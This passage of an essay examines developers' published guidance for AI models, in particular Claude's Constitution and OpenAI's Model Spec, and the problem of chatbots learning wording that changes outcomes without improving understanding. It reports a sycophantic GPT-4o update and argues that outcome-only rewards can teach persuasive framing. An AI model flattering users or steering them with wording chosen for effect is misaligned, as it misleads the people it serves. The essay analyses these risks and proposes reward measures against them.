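Developers' published guidance on how their models should behave covers style as well as safety. Anthropic writes in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that it wants its Claude models to be exceptionally helpful while also being honest, and to avoid deceptive actions. *Claude's Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too* summarises the advice on candour as being "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". In one example, the owner of a pet that died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude needn't claim that nothing could have been done, but can point out that things look clearer in hindsight and that the owner's grief shows how much they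 cared.

This leaves a lot of room for judgement. Both statements may be true, but an owner who hears nothing else could still conclude that the death was unavoidable. A comprehension question would show whether the kind wording had left the owner with a false belief.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a default style that is warm, empathetic and helpful, and that the model can adapt. It also describes guidance on formatting, from bullet points to voice conversations, with the goal of "clarity and usability". That goal fits the evidence better than a fixed rule for or against lists, but developers still need experiments with readers to know when a list achieves it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false premises and added a section on being clear about their capabilities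 and limits.

Written guidance doesn't guarantee the behaviour it describes. *SpecEval* (2025) cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, even though OpenAI's guidance prohibited sycophancy.

### Influence without understanding

Putting the daily limit on its own line helps patients understand the label, which changes what they do. Other wording can change outcomes without improving understanding. Announcing that a child would get the HPV vaccine that day raised vaccination, perhaps without teaching parents more about it, and a warm provider reduced a skin reaction by falsely promising that an inert cream would help. If a developer rewards outcomes alone, a chatbot will learn whatever wording improves them, whether or not it helps people understand.

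There are good reasons to use some of this influence. No wording is neutral, and a doctor who opens by inviting questions also affects what parents choose. Many people would be glad afterwards that someone had been firm with them. Hearing an optimistic statement can even help make it true. Suppose a treatment eases pain in 50% of patients who hear nothing about its prospects, and in 60% of those who hear that it helps most people. The statement is then true of the group that hears it. OpenAI's guidance seems to allow this, since *SpecEval* lists "rational optimism" among the traits that the Model Spec encourages.

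The main argument against it is that such wording can persuade people to follow bad advice just as well, and the reader has no way to tell. A parent can question the doctor, who follows a public guideline, but a chatbot might use the same firm phrasing with millions of people on questions that no guideline covers. People who discover that a chatbot words its reassurance for effect may also stop believing reassurance that is true.

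Someone also has to decide what counts as a better outcome. For the vaccine, public health bodies had made a recommendation based on evidence. In the shopping experiment, the instructions set the requirement, though the researchers decided how much a lower price was worth. But two well-informed patients with the same knee problem can reasonably make different choices about surgery, and a chatbot trained to increase or reduce operations would be wrong for one of them. A company may also be tempted to count a sale or another month's subscription as a good outcome.

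OpenAI's answer is partly procedural. The company writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi describes the Model Spec as a five-level chain of command with specific rules for safety and performance. A chain of command can determine whose instructions a model follows, but it can't determine whether an operation would be good for a particular patient.

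One practical test is to tell readers why the answer is presented that way. Large type for the daily limit works just as well when patients know its purpose. If firm wording stops working once people know it is meant to reduce objections, it probably wasn't working by helping them understand. The test isn't perfect, since people may resent being steered even toward something they want.

A developer could also build the distinction into the reward by subtracting the share of wrong answers that readers accept from the share of right answers they accept. Wording that raises both shares equally would not increase this reward. Clear layout can also raise both, as with the misprinted label, so the reward should also include a measure of comprehension.

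A developer who doesn't reward firmness gives up a benefit when the chatbot is usually right. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time and firm wording raises acceptance by 10 percentage points, then for every 100 answers, people accept 9.5 more right ones and 0.5 more wrong ones. The case for an exception is strongest for advice like the vaccine recommendation, where the evidence is good, a public body has endorsed the goal, and the person can easily say no.
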